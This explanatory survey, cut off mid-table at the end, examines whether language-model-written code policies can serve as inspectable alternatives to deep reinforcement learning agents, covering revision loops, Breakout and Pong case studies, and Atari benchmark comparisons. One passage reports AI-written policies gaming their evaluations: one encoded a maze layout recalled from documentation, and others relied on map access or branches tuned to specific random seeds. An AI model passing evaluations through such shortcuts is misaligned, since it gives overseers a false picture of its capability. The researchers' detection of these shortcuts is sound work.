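# Can code policies written by language models scale as a route to inspectable autonomous agents?

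## What a code policy is and the argument made for it

A code policy is an ordinary computer program that decides, moment by moment, what an autonomous agent does. The agent may be the paddle in a video game, a simulated robot or a car on a simulated track. Engineers have written such programs by hand for decades. In the 2020s large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, began to write them too. Some researchers now propose these programs as an alternative to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, because people can read, test and edit a program, whereas a trained agent is a neural network, made up of many numbers that are set by training and hard to interpret.

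### Policies, rewards and deep reinforcement learning

At each moment an agent receives an *observation*, such as the positions and speeds of the objects on a screen, and responds with an *action*, such as moving left. The environment (the game or simulator) then changes and returns a number, the *reward*. Researchers count the agent's experience in *environment steps*, each made up of one observation and one action. A run from start to finish is an *episode*, and its total reward is the *return*. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action.

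Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, put this formally. A policy is a function π from the history of observations and actions so far to the next action, and the goal is the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{i} \gamma^i R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and γ is a constant, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to one, the sum is the plain return.

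Reinforcement learning searches for such a policy by trial and error. In *deep* reinforcement learning (deep RL), the policy is a neural network, called a *neural policy*. The network takes in the observation as numbers, passes them through layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a preference among actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the stored numbers used in those multiplications and additions.

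Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a common deep RL algorithm and the usual baseline for code policies, though not the strongest one available. It trains a policy, which gives each action a probability, together with a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from the current state. The algorithm runs the policy for a batch of steps and compares what followed each action with the estimate. Actions that did better than estimated become more probable, and the rest become less so. A clip limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, so that one unusual batch does not ruin the policy. *ZeroCode* (2026), which applies PPO to the design of error-correcting codes, uses a full training loss that combines this clipped term with the value function's error and a bonus for keeping the choices somewhat random.

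### A small example: balancing a pole

CartPole, a standard beginner's task, is small enough that both kinds of policy can be shown in full. A pole is attached by a free hinge to a cart that slides along a track. According to *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, the agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, it pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed, so the return cannot exceed 500.

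Trencseni (2019), in *Solving the CartPole Reinforcement Learning problem with Pytorch*, began with the obvious rule of pushing the cart toward the side on which the pole leans. It lasted about twice as long as random pushing, which is to say not long. The rule goes on pushing until the pole is upright, and by then the pole is already swinging fast toward the other side. Adding the angular velocity to the angle cures the problem:

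```
if angle + angular_velocity < 0: push left
otherwise:                       push right
```

Now a pole that leans left but is swinging back quickly gives a positive sum, so the cart starts to slow the pole before it passes the vertical. These two lines are a complete policy, and they keep the pole up for almost all of the 500 steps.

Networks for the same task come in many sizes. Trencseni trained the smallest useful one, a single layer joining four inputs to two outputs, which has 10 parameters (eight weights and two added constants). *Agent Embeddings* (2018) used a network with one hidden layer of 30 units, which has 212 parameters. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, used a more standard PPO network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which has (4 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 2 + 2) = 4,610 parameters.

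| Policy for CartPole | Parameters | Average steps survived, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pushes (Trencseni) | none | about 20 |
| Rule on the angle alone (Trencseni) | none | about 40 |
| Rule on angle plus angular velocity (Trencseni) | none | almost 500 |
| One-layer network, trained (Trencseni) | 10 | 500 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, trained with PPO (Kundu) | 4,610 | 500 |
| The same network with weights written by a language model (Kundu) | 4,610, of which 6 are not zero | 500 |

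A reader can see, without running the program, what the two-line rule does and what it leaves out. The rule doesn't use the cart's position, so nothing in it would stop the cart from drifting to the end of the track if episodes ran longer. The same gap would be far harder to spot in a trained network of 4,610 numbers.

The last row of the table is a neural network that is about as easy to understand as the program. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the PPO network with every weight set to zero and asked for a full set of weights, with no training and no trial runs. Claude filled in six numbers, which make the network compute 1.0 × position + 1.7 × velocity + 19 × angle + 3.5 × angular velocity and push according to the sign of the result. Engineers know this controller from textbooks. The example is therefore readable because the rule is simple, and code makes simple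 rules easy to see. A large part of the dispute over code policies is about whether code helps as much when the rule is not simple.

### What counts as a code policy

A code policy is a program that takes the current observation, along with anything it has stored from earlier steps, and returns an action, with no call to a language model while it acts. A language model wrote it beforehand. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, give the definition as a formula: the policy is a Python program

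$$\hat{\pi}: \mathcal{O} \times \mathbb{N} \to \mathcal{A}$$

that maps an observation and the number of steps elapsed to an action. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, build the condition about language models into their tests. Once evaluation starts, their programs receive observations and return actions, and no model may revise them.

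The definition is broad enough to include some policies with numbers fitted by a search procedure. For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues have the language model write a list of readable quantities, such as a joint's angle or a sine wave of the elapsed time. A random search then fits the matrix of weights that turns these quantities into motor torques. The list can be read like any program, but the matrix is much like a single layer of a neural network, so the difference between code policies and neural policies is partly one of degree.

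Other programs do their own planning. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, asked a model for policies that maximise return, without specifying their form. On some tasks the model wrote controllers that push in proportion to an error. On randomly generated grid worlds it wrote programs that estimate how the world responds to actions and run a planning algorithm, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path method, at every step.

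Four neighbouring designs are easy to confuse with code policies.

**A language model can pick every action**, reading each observation and naming the next move, so each decision comes from a very large neural network. This is also slower and more expensive than running a program. On Atari games, Ahmed and colleagues measured 1.29 seconds per decision for this design, compared with 76.5 microseconds for a PPO network and 11.4 microseconds for their programs. *AutoHarness* (2026) compares code policies with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 16 single-player text games. Running the model cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing.

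*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) presents a short program that steers a four-legged robot through a maze by calling trained skills. One branch amounts to "if this condition holds, mix 95% of the *up* skill with 5% of the *left* skill". Each skill is a neural network trained in advance. A reader can see from the program when each skill runs, but not how the legs move or when a skill might fail.

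In a **written world model with a planner**, the language model writes a program that predicts what the environment will do next, and a separate planner uses it to try out sequences of actions. A reader can check the program's predictions, but the planner's search determines the action. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of code in AI agents, treats acting and modelling an environment as separate roles for code. Ahmed and colleagues timed one system of this design at 46 milliseconds per decision. A code policy that contains a planner comes close to this design, and it is difficult to read for the same reason, since its actions also come from a search.

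**A program distilled from a trained network** can look exactly like a code policy, but it is produced differently. Someone first trains a neural policy, then runs a search for a program that imitates it. Distillation can make a trained agent easier to read, but it doesn't remove the need for training.

### From hand-made languages to Python

The modern history starts with distillation. Verma and colleagues wanted policies that people could read and software could formally check, but in 2018 no system could write such programs freely. They designed a small language for policies and added a *sketch*, a template that fixes the program's rough structure. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed any arrangement of if-then branches, each containing a PID controller, which corrects an error according to its present size, its recent sum and its rate of change. The method trained a neural network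 to drive, then searched for the program whose outputs were closest to the network's. It let that program drive, recorded what the network would have done in the new situations that arose, and searched again.

One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, it adjusts the engine speed toward one target, and otherwise toward a slightly lower one. It uses two of the 29 available sensors. Verma and colleagues could prove limits on its output with standard verification software, whereas the neural driver was too large for the network verifiers of the time. However, the programs lapped about 13% slower than the network on one track and about 45% slower on the other. Twelve hours of searching without the sketch produced no program that could finish the race.

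Later work loosened some of these constraints. Qiu and Zhu attributed the gap between distilled programs and their teachers to the difference between the two kinds of policy, so they removed the teacher. They blended all the programs that a small grammar allows, up to a set depth, into one adjustable formula and trained it directly on reward. Much of the remaining research moved to Karel, a toy language for a robot on a grid with five actions and five yes-or-no perceptions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* that even in Karel, the best methods needed tens of millions of program runs, and that search time grows exponentially with the complexity of the language. To make the search more efficient, they had a language model propose the starting programs. Because language models' training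 data contained plenty of Python and almost no Karel, the model wrote restricted Python, which a converter translated into Karel.

Robotics researchers had separately begun using language models to write policies in Python. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a few examples of commands paired with code, then a new command, and ran the resulting code on a real robot. When told to move a red block to the right for as long as it lay left of a blue bowl, the model wrote a loop that checked both positions and shifted the block five centimetres at a time. The functions that found and moved the objects were often trained networks, so many of these programs belong with the skill-calling designs. The programs also carried out commands rather than maximising a return. Jacky Liang, the first author, names two further weaknesses in Last Week in AI's *Robots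 That Write Their Own Code*: the model got no feedback to help it improve its code, and it was hard to guarantee anything about the code it wrote.

Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) then added feedback by having language models revise Python programs for Atari games based on what happened when the programs ran. By 2026 coding agents were writing the programs. These are language models that edit files, run programs and read the results over many rounds. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, named the practice *heuristic learning*. Weng argues that hand-written rules were usually useful but took too much work to maintain, because each new rule broke an old case until nobody dared to delete anything. In Weng's view, coding agents have made this maintenance easy.

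Small policy languages are still in use. *DiPRL* (2026) learns programs from a fixed grammar. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) uses one restricted language for all 14 of its games so that it can compare a coding agent with an exhaustive search of the same programs. That comparison is not possible in general Python, which allows far too many programs to search. Python also removes the limit that a small grammar put on a program's length and complexity, and that limit was a good part of what made the early programs readable.

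### The argument in four premises

Weng lists explainability first among the advantages of heuristic learning over deep RL, because a written policy can often be put into plain language. The full argument for code policies as inspectable agents has four premises.

1. Code policies perform about as well as neural policies on tasks that matter.
2. This stays true as tasks grow.
3. The programs stay *inspectable* at the size those tasks demand: a reader can work out from the program itself what the agent will do and why, at an affordable cost.
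4. Inspecting a program tells people what the agent will do in situations nobody tested.

If all four premises hold, developers could build capable agents and check their conduct by reading their code. Some strategies for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) would need this. But any one of the premises could fail while the others hold. If the first two held and the third failed, for example, the programs would be strong agents but as opaque as the networks they replaced.

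Premise 1 fails if, on some class of tasks that people care about, the best code policies stay well behind the best neural ones in a fair comparison. The result depends on which algorithm the code is compared with, since a program that beats PPO may still lose to a stronger one. The choice of tasks also matters, because games are useful mainly as stand-ins for robots, vehicles and other machinery. Advocates themselves point to the most likely places to find a refutation. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that their programs fell short in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the policy sets the torque at each joint, and Weng cannot imagine pure Python without a neural network solving ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

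Premise 2 concerns a trend, so no single score can settle it. The evidence against it would be a gap that widens as episodes get longer, more objects interact or observations get closer to raw images. Weng offers a reason to expect some limit. A given coding agent can handle only so much *coupling complexity*, Weng's term for the number of interdependent rules, states and tests that each edit to a program has to respect. Weng also expects stronger models to handle more, so a convincing refutation would have to show the gap persisting from one generation of models to the next.

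Premise 3 can be tested by giving people a program and asking them to predict its actions or find the cause of a failure. The premise is false if they do no better than people who have a trained network and the usual tools for analysing one, or if reading the program takes more effort than anyone would spend. Premise 3 is also in tension with premise 2. In *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns scheduling programs in a small language, deeper programs make stronger policies, but the experiments stop at a depth of four because people struggle to understand large programs. Length alone is a poor guide to how easy a program is to understand, though. Weng would rather maintain 500 lines in clean modules than 80 lines in which every line affects every other.

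Premise 4 requires more than understanding the program. A program's text fixes what the agent does for each observation, but what happens next also depends on the environment, so a reader can follow every line and still misjudge the outcome. In MountainCar, one of the tasks in Kundu's experiments, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Claude repaired a failing network for this task by writing in a one-sentence rule, "push in the direction the car is moving." In four of five attempts the rule also sent the car left from a standstill, which Claude described as a good opening. The car then reached the flag in 1,023 of 1,024 episodes, but in the remaining one it backed into the wall at the left end and ran out of time. One such miss doesn't refute the premise. It would be in doubt if competent readers studied programs, predicted what they would do in new situations,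 and were wrong about as often as people who had seen only the test scores.

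## How a language model writes and revises a code policy

Trencseni found a working CartPole rule by seeing how a simpler one failed. Language models usually write code policies in much the same way, except that software runs the trials and the model fixes the code.

### The basic loop

1. A person describes the task to the model: what the policy will observe, which actions it may return and, in some designs, how the reward works.
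2. The model writes a program.
3. The program plays an episode on its own.
4. Software records the return and the *trajectory*, the full sequence of observations, actions and rewards.
5. The model reads some of this record and writes a revised program, which goes back to step 3.
6. When the budget runs out, the software hands back the program with the best score, which is often not the last one.

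Ahmed and colleagues ran this loop on Pong, an Atari game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's. Software turns each frame into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. The prompt gives the model this list, the available actions and general advice, such as acting on where things are going and studying the moments just before a failure. It leaves out the rules of the game and any example of good play.

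One early program moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and held still once it was within 8 pixels. It scored −8, and the trajectory showed the paddle arriving late again and again. The model (Claude Haiku 4.5) then changed the target:

```
before:  target = ball height
         hold still within 8 pixels
after:   target = ball height + 5 × change in height per tick
         hold still within 4 pixels
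```

If the ball is at height 100 and moving by 3 pixels per tick (one time step), the old program aims at 100 and the new one at 115, where the ball will be five ticks later. The next episode scored +18. The search up to that point had taken seven calls to the model and 25,312 environment steps. A reader can check the repair in a few seconds, but only by reading the code itself, because a comment the model left in the program works through the case of ten ticks, while the code uses five.

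Researchers differ in how much they tell the model. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill supplied the source code of the reward function but nothing about how the environment responds to actions. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) gave the model much more, including notes on the screen layout and a starting program already divided into functions, such as one that predicts the ball's path and one that picks the action. As a test, they left the position of the right-hand wall out of the notes for Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against bricks. The model inferred the position from the trajectory, in which the ball's horizontal velocity flipped from +6 to −6 at x = 152.

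### Three designs

Three methods from 2026 are Prompted Policy Optimization (PromptPO) by Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, Code to Control by Ahmed and colleagues, and heuristic learning by Weng. They differ mainly in how many programs they try between revisions and in what information the model receives before it revises.

| Design | One round | What the model sees next | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
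| PromptPO (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill) | Ten new programs, each tried in the environment | Returns, summary statistics and a short written reflection | The best program from every earlier round |
| Code to Control, on games (Ahmed and colleagues) | One revision after each episode | The latest program, its trajectory and its score | The latest program, with the best one stored separately |
| Heuristic learning (Weng) | As many edits and runs as the coding agent chooses | Logs, test results, videos and traces | The whole project: program, detectors, tests, replays and records |

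In PromptPO, the model first writes its own evaluation function, which reduces the observations from an episode to a few statistics, such as the sum, minimum or maximum of quantities that affect the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill chose summaries because they suspected that a model would struggle to reason through hundreds or thousands of steps. The model then writes ten candidate policies. Software runs them all, picks the one with the highest return and reports its results. The model writes a reflection of three or four sentences that must begin by comparing the new policy with earlier attempts. The next prompt includes the reflections and the best policy from each round so far. If a program raises an error, the model gets the error message and tries again.

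Sampling ten programs at once can matter more than revising them. On Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's randomly generated grid worlds, PromptPO found its best policies in the first round, before the model had seen any feedback. On tasks for a simulated robot arm, it needed one or a few rounds of feedback. Sampling five programs per round instead of ten led to worse final policies, and sampling 20 used more environment steps.

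Code to Control revises the program once after each episode and stops after 20 episodes. The model receives data from individual moments of play, so it could detect a paddle arriving late, a detail easily lost in averages. But it always revises the most recent program, even when an earlier one scored higher.

Heuristic learning grew out of a disappointment. Weng first asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, simply to write a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. The low score gave little guidance, because the fault could have been in the strategy, in the code that located the ball, in the meaning of the actions or in the evaluation. Weng then asked Codex to maintain a complete experimental system instead of a single file. In that system, the agent:

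- tries out the actions and inspects the observations;
- writes *detectors*, pieces of code that find the ball, the paddle and other objects;
- writes the policy and plays full episodes;
- logs every trial and makes videos of the play;
- looks for the cause of each failure and edits the code;
- simplifies the program and reruns old cases to check that they still work.

Programmers call the last kind of check a *regression test*. Weng calls the whole collection, not just the policy file, a *heuristic system*. The records let the agent revisit an old failure or an unsuccessful idea without keeping everything in its context (the text a language model can take into account at one time).

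These loops don't guarantee a readable result, since a coding agent told only to raise the score could write a neural network in Python. Weng's instructions therefore ruled out training one. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the method to controlling moving fluids, similarly restricts the agent to changing the controller's source code and using explicit control laws. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) applies heuristic learning to a long-running competition between game-playing agents.

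### A run in full: Breakout from 99 to 864

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play and scores points by knocking out bricks at the top with it. The game has two walls of bricks, one after the other, each worth 432 points, so the highest possible score is 864. Weng recounts one run in which Codex, using GPT-5.4, reached that maximum.

Codex used its first 9,532 environment steps to find out how the game worked. It located the paddle, ball and bricks by colour in the images, then searched the game's 128 bytes of memory for values that changed along with them. From then on, the program could read positions directly from memory. Codex also found that action 2 moves the paddle right and action 3 moves it left.

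**99.** The first policy computed where the ball would land and moved the paddle there. Suppose the ball is 60 pixels above the paddle, falling at 3 pixels per step and moving right at 2 pixels per step. It will reach the paddle's height in 20 steps, 40 pixels further right, or less far if it bounces off a side wall.

According to the log, the rise from 99 to 387 came from a version with a setting called the tunnel offset at zero. Judging by its name, the offset was probably meant to aim the ball at a gap in the bricks. Weng doesn't diagnose the earlier failure, so the reason for this gain is less clear than for the later ones.

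**From 387 to 507.** The program now returned the ball reliably but had stopped scoring. Codex studied the video and the last few dozen steps of play and found that the ball was stuck in a loop that hit no new bricks. Weng remarks that a human programmer might have kept making the returns more accurate, which was not the problem. To break the loop, Codex added a rule that shifts the program's aim after 1,024 steps without a reward. The aim moves 12 pixels to one side, then 12 to the other, then 6 each way, changing every 256 steps. The ball then hits a different part of the paddle, leaves at a different angle and escapes the loop.

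**From 507 to 839.** The next failure involved fast balls that were already low on the screen. The landing calculation applies only while the ball is above the paddle's level. Below that, the program aimed six steps ahead of the ball, and with a fast ball this carried the paddle too far. Codex shortened the lead to three steps for fast balls, so the aiming rules became:

```
if the ball is falling and not yet below paddle level:
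    aim at the landing point, plus any shift
else if it is falling at 3 or more pixels per step:
    aim 3 steps ahead of the ball
otherwise:
    aim 6 steps ahead of the ball
```

Codex tried many adjustments to gain the last 25 points, from 839 to 864, and many of them did nothing. The problem was that, with only a few bricks left, the loop-breaking rule's shift pulled the paddle away from a ball that was about to land. Codex changed the rule so that, once the score reaches 432, the shift fades out over the last eight steps of the ball's approach. A 12-pixel shift, for example, shrinks to 6 pixels when the ball is four steps away. Codex also added a 2-pixel correction for the one-step delay between an action and the paddle's movement.

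The final program scored 864 in each of three test episodes. Codex then replaced the memory reading with detectors that worked from the screen image. That version scored 310, then 428, and reached 864 after seven episodes and 14,504 steps, once the rule that fades the shift applied throughout the game. Weng warns against treating 14,504 as the number of steps needed to learn the game from images, because the earlier version already contained the strategy.

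The revision log helps a reader understand the finished program. The command that reproduces the maximum score sets 14 numerical constants, including 432, 170, 24 and 8. Many of these numbers would look arbitrary to someone who could read every line of the code but not the log, which shows what failure a rule was meant to repair.

### Separating structure from numbers

The largest jump in the Breakout run, 332 points, came from a small branch that used a different number. Language models are much better at proposing such branches than at choosing the numbers in them, so some designs use a search procedure to set the numbers.

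Code to Control does this on simulated robots, where the readable quantities that the model writes are called *features*. The action is

$$\text{action} = \operatorname{clip}\left(W\,\phi(o,t),\; a_{\min},\; a_{\max}\right)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $t$ is the number of steps elapsed and $\phi(o,t)$ is the list of features. The matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each motor, so each motor's command is a weighted sum of the same features. The clip keeps each command within the motor's allowed range.

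For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors, Ahmed and colleagues gave the model (Claude Opus 4.8) a sample of random movements and asked for 14 features. The features it wrote included a constant, the height and tilt of the body, the forward speed, sums of joint angles, the difference between front and back legs, and two waves that depend only on time. Each motor has one weight per feature, so there are 6 × 14 = 84 weights to fit. The fitting method, Augmented Random Search, nudges all the weights at random, compares the returns from nudges in opposite directions and moves the weights toward the better results. Every weight gets a nudge of the same size, so the software first rescales the features to keep one with large values from dominating.

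The model takes no part in this fitting and is never shown how its features scored. It writes several independent lists of features, the search fits a matrix to each, and the software keeps the best combination. The prompt encourages the model to include features that may not help, because the search can push the weight on a useless feature toward zero but can't add a missing one. The list of features alone is therefore a poor guide to the robot's behaviour. The two time waves on HalfCheetah, for instance, suggest a gait driven by elapsed time, but after fitting, the larger weights were mainly on features of the robot's current physical state.

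*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* provides the most direct evidence that the split helps. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) point out that when a model has to choose both the structure and the numbers, a good structure with poor numbers scores badly, and the search may drop it before finding better values. Their software replaces each number in a program with an adjustable parameter. Before the program is scored, a simple search makes 100 attempts to improve the parameters by changing them randomly. The software also treats programs that differ only in their numbers as the same program, so the model does not see the same idea twice.

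They compared the two approaches on five simulated tasks, giving both the same time limit on each task. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and earns at most 1 point per step.

| Task | Outputs per step | Score with the model's own numbers | Score with tuned numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 1 | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 2 | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged runner | 6 | 159 | 252 |
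| Four-legged robot | 12 | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot | 12 | 34 | 153 |

The gain from tuning grows from 11% on the pendulum to a factor of 4.5 on the Unitree robot. Tasks with more outputs usually need more numbers to be right at the same time, and guessing works worst on such tasks. Tuning added almost no time, because it ran on ordinary processors while the graphics processors generated the next programs. However, Bosio and colleagues used a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might choose better numbers without tuning.

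Tuning can also leave odd code behind. The program for the ball and cup corrects the cup's position only if the distance between ball and cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the condition is always true and the check has no effect. A careful reader will spot this in a program of fewer than 35 lines, but nothing in the search favors removing it.

### How the loop fails

The most common failure is a revision that makes the program worse. Ahmed and colleagues examined 360 Atari episodes, from six games with three runs of 20 episodes each. In 72% of the episodes, the program scored below the best earlier program in its run, and in 28% the score fell by more than a quarter from the previous episode. Every program was valid Python, and none crashed or returned an action the game did not allow. The faults were in the strategy, so checking for errors would not have caught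 them.

Even if programs don't get worse during a run, many will score below the best so far. If the 20 scores in a run were independent random draws with no ties, about 82% would do so, compared with the 72% observed. The timing of the best program is more informative. With random draws, it would typically appear around the middle of the run, but its median position in these runs was episode 5. Most runs therefore made their useful revisions early, although a few were still improving at episode 19. One likely reason is that each revision starts from the latest program, so a bad edit carries over into the next revision. PromptPO reduces this risk by continuing to show the model the best earlier programs.

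A revision loop can also stall when the model gets feedback on too little of the game. Kuang and colleagues could fit only 400 steps of Pong into their model's context, while an evaluation game ran to about 4,000. With feedback from these short stretches alone, the best program scored 7. They then added the score from a full game and a written message matched to that score. For a middling score, the message gave the number of points still needed and suggested better paddle positioning. With both additions, the best program reached the maximum score of 21. Because both were introduced together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

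A person who sets up a loop for revising programs makes choices that can decide the outcome, with few general rules to go by. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, compared revising a program after every step with revising it after a longer stretch of play, running five trials on each of eight Atari games. The longer stretches worked better on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, and the single steps worked better on Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. The starting program also mattered. On two data-analysis tasks, the model edited either one large function or several small ones with the same instructions. The small functions led to the best result on one task and the large function on the other.

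Some programs score well for the wrong reason. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill used a language model to help search their programs for borrowed solutions. They found that a program for a maze task contained the maze's layout, which the model that wrote it had recalled from public documentation, so they switched to a new maze. In Weng's work on a first-person shooting game, early versions relied on access to the map and on branches written for particular random seeds, and the final version dropped both. The score alone would not have revealed the copied maze, so being able to read the policy has a small but real benefit.

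Coding agents may also explore too little. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, by Gumin and colleagues, compares three methods on 14 games, with 20 minutes per game for each method. The first was Codex with GPT-5.5, which wrote and tested whole policies. The second was an exhaustive search without a language model. It tried every program in a small policy language, shortest first, skipping forms known to be redundant. The third, *agentic sketching*, combined the two. Scores are relative to the exhaustive search.

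| Method | Average score | Policies tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Exhaustive search | 1.00 | about 2 million |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | about 171,000 |

In one game, a mouse presses a button to make pieces of cheese appear and then collects them. The exhaustive search found a policy that circles the button, pressing it until the map is full of cheese, and then collects the cheese. This avoids walking back and forth, and the policy scored 12 against the coding agent's 9. Gumin and colleagues later showed the agent the winning policies and asked why it had missed them. It usually answered that it had taken too narrow a view of the task and explored too little. A model's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence, but the agent's 539 policies, against the search's 2 million, also suggest too little exploration.

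The comparison favours exhaustive search in one respect. The policy language contains only one numerical constant, 2.5, so the agent could not make the kind of numerical adjustment that raised the Breakout score from 507 to 839.

Agentic sketching makes better use of the agent, which writes the outline of a policy with one gap in it, such as "if holding nothing, go to the target; otherwise, ___". The agent sets a maximum size for the missing piece and can rule out pieces that would be pointless there. The search tool then tries every remaining possibility in the gap, runs each complete program and returns the best. Code to Control divides the work in a similar way, but its search fills in numbers instead of pieces of logic. With the same model and time limit, agentic sketching beat the agent alone on 13 of the 14 games and tied on the other. A low score from a coding agent working alone is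 therefore weak evidence that no good program exists for the task.

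## What counts as a performance gap

Premise 1 is that code policies perform about as well as neural policies. To test this, researchers can give both kinds of policy equal experience, equal computing power or as much training as each can use, and they can compare scores from typical runs or from the best ones. These choices can determine which kind appears to perform better, as Weng's test of code policies on 57 Atari games shows.

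### Scores on a common scale

A perfect score is 864 in Breakout and 21 in Pong, so averaging raw scores across games would mean little. Researchers instead convert each one to a *human-normalised score*, for which *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the formula

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

A normalized score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches a human with two hours of practice. Some papers report this score as a percentage. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference values. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human earns 30.5, so a raw score of 864 becomes (864 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 29.9. In Pong, random play earns −20.7 and the human earns 14.6, so even a perfect score of 21 becomes about 1.2.

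A few games like Breakout would dominate a mean, so most comparisons use the median. With 57 games, the median is the score on the 29th-best game. An agent with a median near 1 plays about half of the games at roughly human level or better, but it could play its 28 worst games at random without changing the median.

### Four kinds of gap

Let $N(n)$ and $C(n)$ be the scores of neural and code policies after $n$ environment steps. The difference $N(n) - C(n)$ is positive when the networks are ahead.

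- The gap at equal experience is $N(n) - C(n)$, with the same $n$ on both sides. It matters most when experience is expensive, as it is with a real robot.
- The gap after full training is $N(n_1) - C(n_2)$, where each side continues until its score stops rising, however many steps that takes. It bears most directly on premise 1, because someone who deploys an agent cares more about how well it performs than about how fast it learned.
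- The gap at equal cost gives both sides the same computing budget, which has to cover the language model's work as well as the game and any training.
- Any of these gaps can compare typical runs or best runs, and the two can differ a great deal.

*GREMLIN* (2026) illustrates the last point. It tests a machine-discovered learning rule by training five neural agents per game, each from a different random start. In Space Invaders, three of the five scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34. DQN, an older deep RL algorithm, averaged 297. The new rule nearly matches DQN when judged by its best agent, but its average over all five is only about 177.

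Even step counts can mislead, because some papers count frames and others count decisions. *GREMLIN* warns against assuming that the units match. Most deep RL agents for Atari choose an action once every four frames, so a billion frames amount to 250 million decisions for them. Weng's programs act on every frame, so each of their steps is one frame.

### Weng's 342 runs

Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* describes a batch of 342 runs covering 57 games. Each game had three runs with the screen image as input and three with the game's 128 bytes of memory. In each run, Codex received the same instructions and worked on one game without human help. It could not train a neural network or read the game's source code. Every step it used to explore the game or debug a program counted toward a budget of 20 million frames, and it could not stop early just because its score had stopped improving.

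Weng compared the programs with two implementations of PPO, one from OpenAI's Baselines library (PPO2) and one from a library called CleanRL.

| Comparison of median scores | Code | PPO2 | CleanRL PPO | Code appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 million steps | 0.32 from images, 0.26 from memory | clearly lower | clearly lower | ahead |
| Near 10 million steps | 0.81 from images, 0.59 from memory | 0.88 | 0.92 | behind |
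| Better kind of input for each game, at the end | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.98 | about level |
| Best single run for each game | 1.18 | no matching figure | no matching figure | ahead |

Code policies lead early because one good edit can produce a competent policy, while PPO improves gradually. By 10 million steps, PPO is ahead of the programs that work from images by 0.07 to 0.11 and of those that read memory by about 0.3.

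In the third comparison, code falls between the two PPO implementations. But from the second comparison to the third, PPO2 drops from 0.88 to 0.80 and CleanRL rises from 0.92 to 0.98. Those shifts are about as large as the gaps between code and PPO, so the order of the three methods in the third comparison is weak evidence that one performs better than another.

The figure of 1.18 comes from choosing the best of six runs for each game (two kinds of input, three repeats), which together used about six times the experience of one run. Choosing the best run also raises the figure through luck, since the best of six random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. A developer could reasonably write six programs and keep the best, but a fair comparison would also take the best of six PPO runs, then retest both selected policies on new episodes.

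Results also vary from game to game. Both code and PPO score far above the human in Breakout, Krull, Double Dunk, Boxing and Demon Attack. Code does relatively well in Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO is much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. In several of the games where PPO is stronger, a player who survives keeps collecting points, so small improvements in reaction or aim can add up to large scores. Skiing is hard for deep RL because it is difficult to tell which earlier actions led to a good or bad result. A programmer who understands the game can write a sensible steering rule without having to work that out from rewards. These explanations fit the results but are untested in this batch.

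### What can bias the comparison

The choice of baseline may matter most. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) trains several algorithms for 10 million frames, almost the same amount of play as Weng's 9.7 million steps.

| Method | Median score after about 10 million frames |
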